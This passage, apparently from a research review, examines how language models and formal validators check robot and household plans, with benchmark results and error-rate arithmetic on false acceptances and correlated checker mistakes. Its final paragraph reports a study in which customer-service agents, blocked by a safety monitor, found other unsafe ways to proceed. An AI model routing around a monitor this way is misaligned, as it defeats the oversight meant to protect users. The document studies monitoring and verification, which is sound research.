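These results conflict with the study of the two models' internal activity, which used the same four prompts. In that study, step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by more than 45 points on questions where the requirement didn't apply. In CORE-100, it barely changed how well GPT-5.4 told the versions apart.

A likely reason is that CORE-100 uses a simple program to read off the chosen option, whereas Li, Krishnan and Padman used a language model as judge. Li and colleagues tested such a judge by having GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers. It made no mistakes when it saw only the question, the correct answer and the response. When they also told it about the requirement from the other version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the cases where the requirement didn't apply. If the judge in the earlier study had similar information, many of the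 answers it marked wrong were correct.

### Showing a model the finished plan

Checking a plan that says "walk to the car wash, then wash the car" is different from choosing between walking and driving, because the checker can go through the plan one step at a time. The person and the car both start at home. After the walk, the person is at the car wash but the car is still at home, so the washing step is impossible. The same kind of step-by-step procedure made Gemini much better at checking block-stacking plans.

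This works only if the checker records where the car is, the same fact that models overlook when choosing whether to walk or drive. They can overlook it even when they write out the steps. In one of Opper's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

None of these studies compares the two tasks directly. Jo comes closest, having tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a version of the question with a distance of 100 metres. Without further instructions, the model got it wrong in all 20 runs. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the person walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. But as Jo acknowledges, this follow-up question reveals the flaw. Someone who needs a plan checked doesn't know where the flaw is, so they can't write such a question.

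A more general instruction also helped. Jo had the model describe the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, and it was right in 17 of 20 runs. In all 17, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures its description focused on the person. Telling the model that the car was parked in the driveway, without this template, produced only six right answers. A prompt for checking plans might therefore work better if it first instructs the model to state what has to be true for the goal to be met.

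The order of reasoning and verdict also matters. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the template to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 runs. Jo then placed the template inside the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching product, which also told the model to lead with specifics. There, the model was right in either none or six of 20 runs, depending on the user profile in the prompt. One answer began with "Short answer: Walk." and then worked out that the car had to be there. A check that asks for the verdict first may produce a wrong verdict followed by a correct analysis.

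Both of Jo's studies use a single question, with no version in which walking is the right answer, so it is unclear whether the template made the model better at recognising the requirement or just more inclined to answer "drive".

SaliTrap has a similar gap. Every request in it contains something impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The requests describe a flawed plan and ask for help with it, which is closer to a plan check than a choice between two options is. Two models did substantially better on the benchmark when Wu and colleagues told them to verify first that the task was feasible.

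A proper experiment would show models both "walk to the car wash and wash the car" and "walk to the car wash and buy a gift card", and ask whether each plan works. It would count false acceptances of the first plan and false rejections of the second, and compare them with the mistakes the same models make when they choose a plan themselves.

### Do trick questions predict anything?

One objection to all these tests is that a robot's owner will rarely ask it trick questions. A model could fail the car wash question and still judge ordinary plans well, or pass it and judge them badly.

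In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026), Gevers and Daelemans tested whether 23 freely available models' scores on four well-known common-sense tests predicted their performance on eight other tasks. One of the four, Physical IQA, asks about everyday uses of objects. Because some models may simply be better at everything, they controlled for each model's size and its scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science. They also checked whether a pattern found in five families of models held for a sixth.

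The common-sense tests consistently improved predictions on only a few of the eight tasks. One of the two clearest successes was TRIP, which involves judging whether described events are physically plausible and keeping track of objects and what each action requires. TRIP is the task most like checking a plan, so the result is more encouraging for plan checking than for common sense in general.

The evidence is indirect, though. The study used standard multiple-choice tests instead of trick questions, and its models came from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The eight tasks were also small, with only about 100 examples in TRIP. No one has tested whether success on the car wash question predicts success at checking plans.

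Another objection is that some reported failures are faults of the test. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined six physics benchmarks. On three of them, they reviewed questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. The model was at fault in only four of 152 cases. In the others, the question or its reference answer was defective, or the grader had rejected a correct answer, for example because its formula was written in a different form. On another benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review, partly because the physicists removed many flawed questions.

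Everyday questions can have the same faults. BrainBench contains three questions that no model answered correctly in any run, and these should get a similar review. One of the benchmark's printed examples asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. The expected answer is to sail, because the boat has to be there, but a boat that needs repairs may not be fit to sail.

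The distance experiment by Li and colleagues has a similar problem. One question is whether someone with a flat tyre should walk or drive to a tyre shop, and they count "drive" as correct. But elsewhere in the paper, they list driving on a flat tyre as an example of an action whose precondition is violated. A model that recommends walking to the shop for help is therefore marked wrong, even though its answer may be more sensible.

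This objection applies less to CORE-100, because the researchers dropped scenarios if the raters disagreed about them or the requirement was debatable. The models still missed more than a quarter of the requirements that an object be present, so faulty questions probably don't explain all of the weakness.

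## Plans that depend on the state of the scene

Unlike the car wash question, which mentions the car, a household plan can depend on something its text doesn't mention, such as a cup of tea standing on the book the robot is about to pick up. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a robot has to fetch an envelope from under a book with a cup on top. The robot has to predict that sliding the book will also move the cup, and so decide to move the cup first.

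Suppose the robot only has to fetch the book. Two plans come to mind, and each works in one room and fails in the other:

| Plan | Nothing on the book | Full cup on the book |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the book away | works | the cup moves or tips over |
| Lift the cup off, then take the book | impossible, as there is no cup to lift | works |

A checker that reads only the goal and the plan gets the same text for both rooms, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts and has to guess whether anything is on the book. If a cup stands on the book in one room out of ten, a checker that always approves "pull the book away" is right 90% of the time. But its false acceptance rate is 100%, because it approves the plan in every room where the plan is flawed. Better reasoning can't fix this, since the missing fact isn't in the text. The checker could answer "fine if nothing is on the book", but somebody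 would still have to check whether that condition holds.

VAL couldn't account for the cup either unless someone had included it in the initial state, because ordinary PDDL treats any fact missing from that state as false.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, measured how far a model gets without seeing the scene. Their benchmark has 522 questions about photographs and video clips, which people can answer at a glance. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 25 models, answered 53.6% correctly with the pictures and 6.6% without them. Most of its successes without pictures came on questions with two possible answers, where it picked a side and made up details to support it. A plan checker that did the same would describe a room it had never seen. (The drop would be smaller for ordinary plans, because the researchers chose questions that require the picture.)

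### Three ways to get the cup wrong

Giving the checker a camera image removes the need to guess, but the checker can still go wrong in three ways:

| Source of error | What happens with the book and the cup |
|---|---|
| Misreading the scene | The checker doesn't notice that the cup is on the book. |
| Mispredicting the effect | It notices the cup but expects it to stay where it is when the book slides out. |
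| Not knowing the robot's limits | It recommends lifting the cup off, but this robot can't hold a full cup level. |

All three end in spilled tea, but they need different remedies. A second camera angle might help a checker that overlooked the cup, but it won't help one that saw the cup and expected it to stay put.

### Misreading the scene

On the physical and spatial questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense, people scored 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from all the models by cause. In 53% of them, the model had misperceived something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced. Another 41% were about things the picture only implies, such as what is behind an obstacle, and just 5% came from faulty logic.

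Errors about size and fit caused 62% of the failures on questions about whether an action is feasible and 56% on questions about what is within reach. Both kinds of question matter for checking a robot's plan. Elorian, which built the benchmark with Scale AI, gives an example in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). It shows a photograph of a long library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. The books would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that there was too little space. If these models had been checking a plan to put two books on that shelf, they would have rejected it even though it was good.

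Asking the same model again didn't help here, although repeated readings did help Gemini check its block-stacking plans. Taking a vote among a model's answers works when its mistakes are random, but these models made the same mistake every time. Asking a different model may not help much either. When at least five models got a question wrong, typically about 80% of them failed for the same reason.

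A model that judges a situation well from a written description can still judge it badly through a robot's camera. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read a description. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these aren't everyday rates. Still, the results suggest that good answers to text-only questions, like those about the car wash, are a poor guide to how a model will judge a plan from a camera image.

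### Mispredicting the effect

SpaceCast-Bench tests perception and prediction separately. A model gets photographs of a real room. Some questions are about the room as it is. Others describe a change in words, such as moving one object, and ask how things would then be arranged, without showing the model the result.

| | Room as it is | One object moved, turned or removed | Whole room rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
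| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.1% | 45.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.8% | 43.2% | 66.6% |
| Guessing | 23.8% | 27.0% | 27.4% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest overall of the 21 models, at 58.0%, while people scored 87.2%. The middle column is the most relevant to plans because a household robot usually moves one thing at a time.

The comparison between the first two columns is slightly unfair, because only the unchanged rooms include questions about which objects would move along with another object, and these questions were fairly easy. Without them, Qwen3.7-Plus would have scored about 60% on unchanged rooms, still far above its 43.2% in the other column.

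The closest questions to the case of the cup on the book are those easier ones, which ask the model to name everything that would move if someone moved a given object. Qwen3.7-Plus got 80.4% of them right and GPT-5.6 Luna got 74.2%. So a current model will probably work out that the cup moves with the book, though it may fail about one time in five. Working out where the cup ends up relative to everything else is harder.

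Much of the apparent difficulty with prediction also comes from misreading the photographs. When Li, Su and colleagues added a written description of the room's original three-dimensional layout, the commercial models they tested gained 30.7 percentage points on average. Given these positions, the models could often work out the consequences. Step-by-step reasoning did not consistently help, unlike in the block-stacking experiments, where the starting positions were given in words. With photographs, a model could reason carefully from a layout it had misread.

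### Balance, levers and inertia

A checker may also need some knowledge of physics. *PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested 22 models with multiple-choice questions about balance, levers and inertia (the tendency of an object to stay at rest or keep moving). All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Balance | Levers | Inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 76.2% | 77.5% |
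| o4-mini | 52.5% | 57.1% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 66.7% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.5% | 61.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.0% | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Average of all 22 | 40% | 48% | 61% |

The paper's text gives the range as 25% to 85%, but the lowest score in its results table is 15%, in the third-to-last column. The averages above come from the table, and those in the text are higher. Small differences between models mean little because most scores rise in steps of about five points, which suggests there were only about 20 questions of each type.

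In one of the inertia scenes, which resembles the cup on the book, a sheet of paper slides out quickly from under an object. The inertia questions asked about either an object's stability or its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90% of the stability questions right but 10% of the position questions, and GPT-5 got 95% and 60%. Part of the gap may come from stability questions offering a simpler choice, mostly whether something moves or stays still. For a full cup near the edge of a table, a checker needs to get both stability and position right.

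Mak and colleagues found two common mistakes. Models misread small details, such as the labels that give an object's mass, or stopped reasoning too early. Some compared the masses on the left and right without checking whether the objects were on the lever. The first mistake is a misreading of the scene and the second is closer to a misprediction, but both are scored as wrong answers.

Scores also depended on whether the videos were real or simulated. GPT-5 scored 70% on balance questions with real videos and 35% with simulated ones, while DeepSeek-R1 did better on the simulated ones. A developer who tests a checker only in a simulator could therefore misjudge how well it will work in a real kitchen.

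### Solving a puzzle without predicting the result

A model that can complete a task may still be poor at judging plans for it. In *Acting Without Knowing*, Allen (2026) gave multimodal models virtual physics puzzles in which they had to place a tool to change how objects in the scene moved. After each attempt, the models saw what happened and could try a different placement. They sometimes solved quite varied puzzles this way, but even when an action succeeded, they often predicted its consequences incorrectly. They also applied what they had learned to new actions less consistently than people did.

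This matters for plan checking because a checker has to predict the result before anything moves. A robot that learns by trial and error can pull the book, see the cup fall, and do better next time, but a checker has to prevent the first spill. A high success rate on physical tasks is therefore weak evidence that the same model can check plans for them.

*ENACT* (2026) found a similar gap in simulated household activities. Models had to put shuffled pictures in the order that a list of actions would produce, or put shuffled actions in the order that matched a series of pictures. They were consistently better at the second task, but checking a plan in advance is like the first. They also fell further behind people as the sequences got longer.

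One could instead have a video generator show what the plan would do, but the video may show the plan working when it wouldn't. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a real robot arm that reached for a piece of fruit and missed, while the generated video showed the gripper lifting the fruit. A checker that relied on the video would accept the failed grasp. In SpaceCast-Bench, generated pictures of the outcome helped models much less than written measurements of the starting layout. Some of the pictures had missing or deformed objects, and models often gave wrong answers even when the picture was good.

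### Checking a robot's plan from a picture

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) combined these abilities in *Guardian*. They trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to check plans for robot arms. The model receives the task, the plan and a picture of the starting scene, reasons through the steps, and decides whether the plan is correct. If it rejects the plan, its explanation goes back to the planner as a hint.

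To get enough flawed plans for training, the researchers altered correct ones. They changed an object or its destination, put steps in the wrong order, removed a step, or added one that contradicted the rest. They then tested several checkers on two sets of plans for real robots:

| Checker | RoboFail, 30 plans | UR5-Fail, 140 plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 85% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 53% | 67% |
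| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, trained on the same data as Guardian | 70% | 83% |
| Guardian-8B | 70% | 89% |

Training helped Cosmos-Reason2 a good deal. Guardian's lead over GPT-4o is less impressive, since three percentage points on 30 plans is a single plan.

These are accuracies, which combine false acceptances and false rejections. But UR5-Fail has about as many sound plans as flawed ones, so the two error rates must add up to about twice the overall error rate. That is 22% for Guardian and 30% for GPT-4o:

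| If the errors were... | Guardian: false acceptances | Guardian: false rejections | GPT-4o: false acceptances | GPT-4o: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all false acceptances | 22% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| evenly split | 11% | 11% | 15% | 15% |
| all false rejections | 0% | 22% | 0% | 30% |

At worst, then, Guardian passed about one flawed plan in five.

Many of the flaws may also be visible without the picture. If the task is to move the red block and the plan picks up the blue one, a checker can find the mistake from the text alone, and the same is true of most contradictory steps. But finding a missing step can require the picture. If someone deletes "lift the cup off" from the plan for fetching the book, only the picture shows that the step was needed. Rerunning the test without images, as Guo and colleagues did with theirs, would show how much the checkers relied on the scene.

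Guardian can also compare pictures from before and after a step to judge whether the step worked. It did this with 77% to 86% accuracy on three test sets. This can catch a missed grasp, which could not have been predicted by checking the plan, and the robot can then try again. Because the comparison happens after the step, it is too late to help in the tea example.

### The robot's own limits

A checker can correctly read the scene and predict what each action would do, and still approve a plan that this particular robot can't carry out. The rules of SIMMER's simulated kitchen included the limit that the robot could hold only one thing at a time. Most of a real robot's limits, such as how steadily it can carry a full cup, are harder to write down.

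The steps of a plan can differ surprisingly in difficulty. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with three-fingered hands. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

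The test measured control, not plan checking, but it shows that a checker would need information about what the particular robot can do. A checker that judged "Put the dish in the dishwasher" by what people can do would approve the step, even though this robot would nearly always fail at it.

The robot's limits also depend on the model controlling it. With the same body and the same ten tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Besides a description of the robot's arms and hands, a checker would therefore need a record of how often the robot had managed each kind of step with its current controller. For the book under the cup, the useful figure is how often the robot has moved a full cup without spilling.

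## Combining language-model checks with formal ones

VAL rejects any plan that breaks a written rule, but it accepts the tea plan with the upside-down cup. A language model may notice the cup, but it can also miss a plain violation. The best-known proposal for combining the two kinds of check is *LLM-Modulo*, which Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues put forward in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). In their scheme, sound programs decide whatever people have managed to write down, and language models advise on the rest. It works as a loop:

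1. A language model proposes a plan.
2. It translates the plan into the format that each checking program, or *critic*, can read.
3. *Hard critics* check correctness, such as preconditions, deadlines and resources. VAL can be one of them. *Soft critics* judge style and preferences, and these may be language models.
4. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the language model tries again.

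The system returns a plan once all the hard critics approve it. If the translation is right, that plan is valid under the written model, however unreliable the language model is. With a weak language model, the system can fail to return any plan. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, the loop solved 70% of problems in a delivery puzzle but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where the language model rarely proposed anything usable.

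People help write the rules once for each domain, and users fill in the gaps in a request once for each problem. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the loop. Having a person prompt the model repeatedly takes too much time, and someone who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer. This is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

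Common-sense errors can still get through because a plan needs only the hard critics' approval. A soft critic could object to pouring into an upside-down cup, but VAL would approve the plan and the system could still return it. Preventing this requires either giving the language model a veto or adding an upright-cup requirement to the formal model.

### Travel plans with up to ten attempts

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma et al., 2024) tested the loop on 180 travel requests, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for $1,400. The critics were short programs. Some checked explicit limits, such as the budget, and others checked common-sense expectations, such as not repeatedly eating at the same restaurant. The language model had up to ten attempts for each request.

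In a follow-up, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, ran the same test with newer models:

| Model | One attempt, no critics | With critics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25.0% |

The loop raised GPT-4 Turbo from 8 acceptable plans to 37. It found no acceptable plan for the other 143 requests, which is better than booking a bad trip. The gains were larger on some easier tasks, such as calendar scheduling, where GPT-4o rose from 56.1% to 83.3%. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably need fewer attempts.

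The comparison gives the loop an advantage because its critics came from the benchmark's own scoring code. The language model had up to ten tries with hints from these critics, compared with one try and no hints without the loop.

The common-sense critics helped. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 9 acceptable plans with all the critics, 5 with only the common-sense ones and 3 with only those for explicit limits. But the common-sense critics applied rules that people had already thought of and turned into code, and no language model judged whether a plan made sense. GPT-4 Turbo could write much of that code with small corrections, once a person had told it what each critic should check. The results therefore support using sound critics but don't test a language model's advice.

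### Giving the language model a veto

The simplest way to act on the language model's advice is to require a plan to pass both checks. Suppose the plan is again "fill kettle, boil kettle, put bag in cup, pour", and a camera has reported that the cup is upside down. VAL accepts the plan. The language model checks the plan against the report, and if it rejects the plan, the robot doesn't pour. If it misses the problem, the plan passes both checks and the robot spills the water on the counter.

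The obvious way to address the language model's objection is to turn the cup over first, but the formal model has no action for this, so VAL can't validate the repaired plan. Someone has to add the action before the plan can pass both checks.

Running VAL first makes sense because it is fast and removes plainly impossible plans. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend using validators to block inapplicable actions, which were the most common failure in their tests.

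*Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (Bachner and Gamliel, 2025) describes a small demonstration along these lines. A conventional planner found a seven-step plan to fetch a beer from the fridge and open it. The plan left the fridge door open because the goal didn't mention the door. A language model, acting as a "common sense supervisor", added a step to close it.

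Their program then returns the rewritten plan without a second formal check, which is risky because a sensible addition can make the plan invalid. For example, closing the door might require a free hand when the robot is holding the bottle. If both checks have to pass, the plan must go back to VAL after every edit by the language model.

A language model's check of a plan can also reveal a fault in the written model. *UniDomain* (2025) describes a system that builds such models from recorded demonstrations. A planner uses the new model to solve a difficult test problem, and a language model checks the solution for steps that violate physics or common sense. The system discards a model if it can't arrive at a satisfactory version.

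### Turning an objection into a written rule

A language model with a veto has to catch the same mistake again in every plan. Alternatively, the language model can suggest missing preconditions for a person to approve, and VAL can enforce them. For the tea plan, it might suggest the precondition "cup upright". If a person agrees, they add it to the written model, along with an action for turning the cup over. VAL then rejects the original plan but accepts a version that turns the cup over before the bag goes in. VAL will also catch an upside-down cup in every later plan, if the initial state records which way up the cup is.

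Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, tried this on a larger scale. GPT-4 drafted the preconditions and effects of 41 actions, many of them for a household robot. It went through the actions twice, because a later action can introduce a fact that matters to an earlier one. For instance, the action for opening furniture introduces the fact that a cupboard can be shut, and the robot can't take anything out of a shut cupboard. People then corrected the drafts in plain English, which meant checking 41 actions once instead of checking every plan. A conventional planner used the corrected model to solve 48 tasks.

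This approach still faces the qualification problem, because the person can approve only what the language model suggests or what they come up with on their own. *VReAct* (2026) therefore recommends that developers of software agents run a language-model judge during development and turn each problem it repeatedly catches into a fixed rule. Once the system is in use, the judge should handle only the questions that no rule can settle.

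The written rules may also be wrong. The tea model, for example, requires a full kettle for pouring, although half a kettle would fill a cup. But a careless correction to the model can hide a real flaw in the plan. In one prompt, *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (2023) asks a language model to choose the most reasonable change to the initial state that would make a given plan executable. For the tea plan, the quickest such change is to record the cup as upright. VAL would then accept the plan even though the real cup was still upside down.

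### Choosing among plans that VAL has accepted

In the most cautious arrangement, the language model only ranks plans that have already passed the formal check. It can't let an invalid plan through, so its mistakes can only lead to a worse choice among valid ones. Similarly, in *On the Roles of LLMs in Planning* (2024), a language model sorts sets of actions that already satisfy the formal constraints. The planner tries them in that order, so a poor ranking mainly slows the search.

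This arrangement does not solve the problem of the upside-down cup. The original tea model allows three valid four-step plans, which differ only in when the bag goes into the cup. All three include pouring water over an upside-down cup, so whichever plan a language model ranks first will have this flaw.

Adding an optional "turn cup over" action would help only if a plan that uses it is among the candidates. Planners that look for the shortest plan leave out steps that the written goal doesn't need, such as closing the fridge door in the beer example. Ranking therefore requires a varied set of candidates. The language model could also be allowed to answer "none of these", but that would give it a veto again.

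### How many flawed plans get through

When a language model has a veto, the share of flawed plans among those it accepts depends on its error rates and on how many plans were flawed to begin with. If f is the share of flawed plans, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, then

share of accepted plans that are flawed = f·a / (f·a + (1 − f)(1 − r)).

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 plans are flawed. The table uses GPT-4's error rates on block-stacking plans and GPT-5's when it judged plans directly:

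| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 18.55% | about 0.5% |
| False rejection rate | 15.48% | about 0.35% |
| Flawed plans accepted | 37 | 1 |
| Sound plans accepted | 676 | 797 |
| Flawed share of accepted plans | 5.2% | about 0.12% |

A plan that passes the same check is more likely to be flawed when the planner is worse. If half of all plans are flawed, then at GPT-4's error rates, 18% of the plans it accepts are flawed.

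Both pairs of error rates come from puzzles with every rule written down, so neither shows how often a model would miss an unstated requirement. Somewhat closer evidence comes from *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tested whether models notice a missing premise in a chain of reasoning. The detection rate depended heavily on the prompt. The last column applies the same arithmetic to 1,000 cases of which 200 are flawed:

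| Prompt | Omissions caught | Sound chains flagged | Flawed share of accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 31% | 20% | 17.7% |
| Lists the types of error | 79% | 20% | 6.2% |
| Targets omissions | 90% | 50% | 4.8% |

With the general prompt, the check would reject a fifth of the good cases and barely reduce the share of flawed ones. If plan checks behave similarly, a model that scores very well on block puzzles could still be poor at catching flaws such as upside-down cups. VAL doesn't improve these figures when the flaw lies outside its written model, because it accepts every such plan.

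### When two checks share their mistakes

An obvious remedy is to ask two language models and require both to approve. If each accepts 18.55% of flawed plans, multiplying the rates suggests that only 3.4% will get past both. But the correct calculation is

P(both accept a flawed plan) = P(A accepts it) × P(B accepts it, given that A did).

The second factor equals B's usual rate only if the two models' mistakes are independent. If the plans that fool A also tend to fool B, it is higher. For the same 1,000 plans and GPT-4's error rates, the results are:

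| How often B repeats A's mistakes | Flawed plans accepted | Sound plans rejected | Flawed share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 7 | 229 | 1.2% |
| Half the time | 19 | 186 | 2.9% |
| Always | 37 | 124 | 5.2% |

Two models are likely to share some mistakes because they may have learned from much the same text, and two copies of one model certainly have. They may also lack the same fact. If the description doesn't mention the cup's position, neither model will have that information.

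The same problem arises between a planner and its checker. GPT-4 accepted 38% of the flawed block plans it had written itself, about twice its average rate, though this may be because those plans were more plausible than the artificial ones.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations for questions about medical images. Six models judged the same wrong answers without being told which model had written them. Even after the study adjusted for how often each model approves answers and how convincing each error is, all six were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

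Even when the proposed answer was hidden, models answering the question afresh gave the same wrong answer, or a compatible one, 79% of the time. A better method had the model identify a specific visible difference between the proposed answer and an alternative, then report what the image showed without seeing either answer. This lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. For the tea plan, the equivalent would be to ask whether the cup's opening faces up or down before mentioning the plan.

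Results from other tasks are similar. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check answers to problems ranging from Sudoku to common-sense questions. Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when the checker came from a different family of models. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Self-checking may help little partly because newer models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find.

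The evidence is weaker for household plans. When Hariharan and colleagues paired each judge with each planner, three of the four judges did best with their own model as planner. But people had made most of the errors in those recordings, so the judges rarely checked their own model's mistakes, and the result is only weak evidence that shared mistakes don't matter.

Using a different model does not guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. This overlap may be increasing as models improve.

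The checker's ability matters too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

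A check by the same model can still be useful. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models judged their own answers correctly 70–87% of the time and that the resulting corrections fixed more answers than they spoiled. But multiplying the error rate of such a check by that of another check will make the pair look safer than it is.

### A checker trained on broken plans

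Another way to get a second opinion less like the first is to train a different kind of program. In March 2026, Hao, Li and colleagues presented *GNNVerifier*, which checks plans made of calls to software tools. Its standard example is a plan that creates a poster and a chart, then sends each to the tool meant for the other. Every step sounds reasonable by itself, so a language model can easily miss the swap.

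GNNVerifier represents the plan as a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow for each dependency. A *graph neural network* repeatedly updates its representation of each step with information from neighbouring steps. It then scores the whole plan and estimates the risk of error for every step and arrow.

The researchers created flawed plans for training by taking correct ones and replacing a tool with a similar one, deleting steps, or merging several steps into one. They made sure each tool's output still fitted the next one's input, so that the network couldn't rely on a simple mismatch to detect the flaws.

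If a new plan scores too low, a language model may replace the risky steps or insert new ones at the risky arrows. The system keeps the new version only if its score is higher. The table shows how many of GPT-4o's plans exactly matched the reference plan in four test collections:

| | Original plan | GPT-4o revises it | Rule check on tool inputs | GNNVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI workflows | 34.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 43.8% |
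| Multimedia | 49.6% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 58.6% |
| Everyday services | 72.8% | 48.2% | 72.8% | 78.8% |
| UltraTool | 36.8% | 30.8% | 42.4% | 42.8% |

Hao and colleagues report a 16% improvement over the rule check, which they label VeriPlan. This figure is relative and averaged over three ways of producing the plans. The share of exact matches rose from 48.5% to 56.2%. The rule check was much simpler than the original VeriPlan, as it only tested whether one tool's output could serve as the next one's input.

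The graph structure was important. Replacing the network with one that passes no information between steps made the revised plans for AI workflows slightly worse than the originals.

GNNVerifier isn't a sound validator, and it needed thousands of reference plans for training. It relies partly on how often tools follow one another in those plans, so it may wrongly flag an unusual plan as bad. It also can't detect a kind of flaw that appears in neither its training examples nor its description of the plan, so a kitchen version would need examples with upside-down cups.

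### What it costs to reject good plans

Rejecting a good plan causes delay because the planner has to produce another. This matters more when flawed plans are rare. At GPT-4's error rates, if 200 of 1,000 plans are flawed, the check stops 163 of them and rejects 124 good plans. If only 20 are flawed, it stops 16 and rejects 152 good plans, more than nine for every flawed plan stopped. The check is then worthwhile only if a flawed plan does over nine times as much damage as a needless rejection. That could easily be true for a plan involving a gas hob, but not for one that risks only a badly folded towel.

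In a loop, frequent rejections of correct answers can prevent success. Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on puzzles that require colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and adding the self-check reduced the share of puzzles it solved from 16% to 2%.

A planner may also respond to an unfounded objection by adding steps. In experiments by Grigorev and colleagues, all three rival checking methods increased the number of unnecessary actions. Each extra step takes time and gives the robot another chance to drop something.

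Revision can also make a good plan worse. In the everyday-services collection that Hao and colleagues used, exact matches fell from 72.8% to 48.2% when GPT-4o revised its own plans without a separate checker. The revised plans used almost the same tools but connected them differently. Only exact matches counted, so some of the revised plans may still have worked, but the fall is too large to dismiss.

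Even justified rejections don't ensure that an agent completes its task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.
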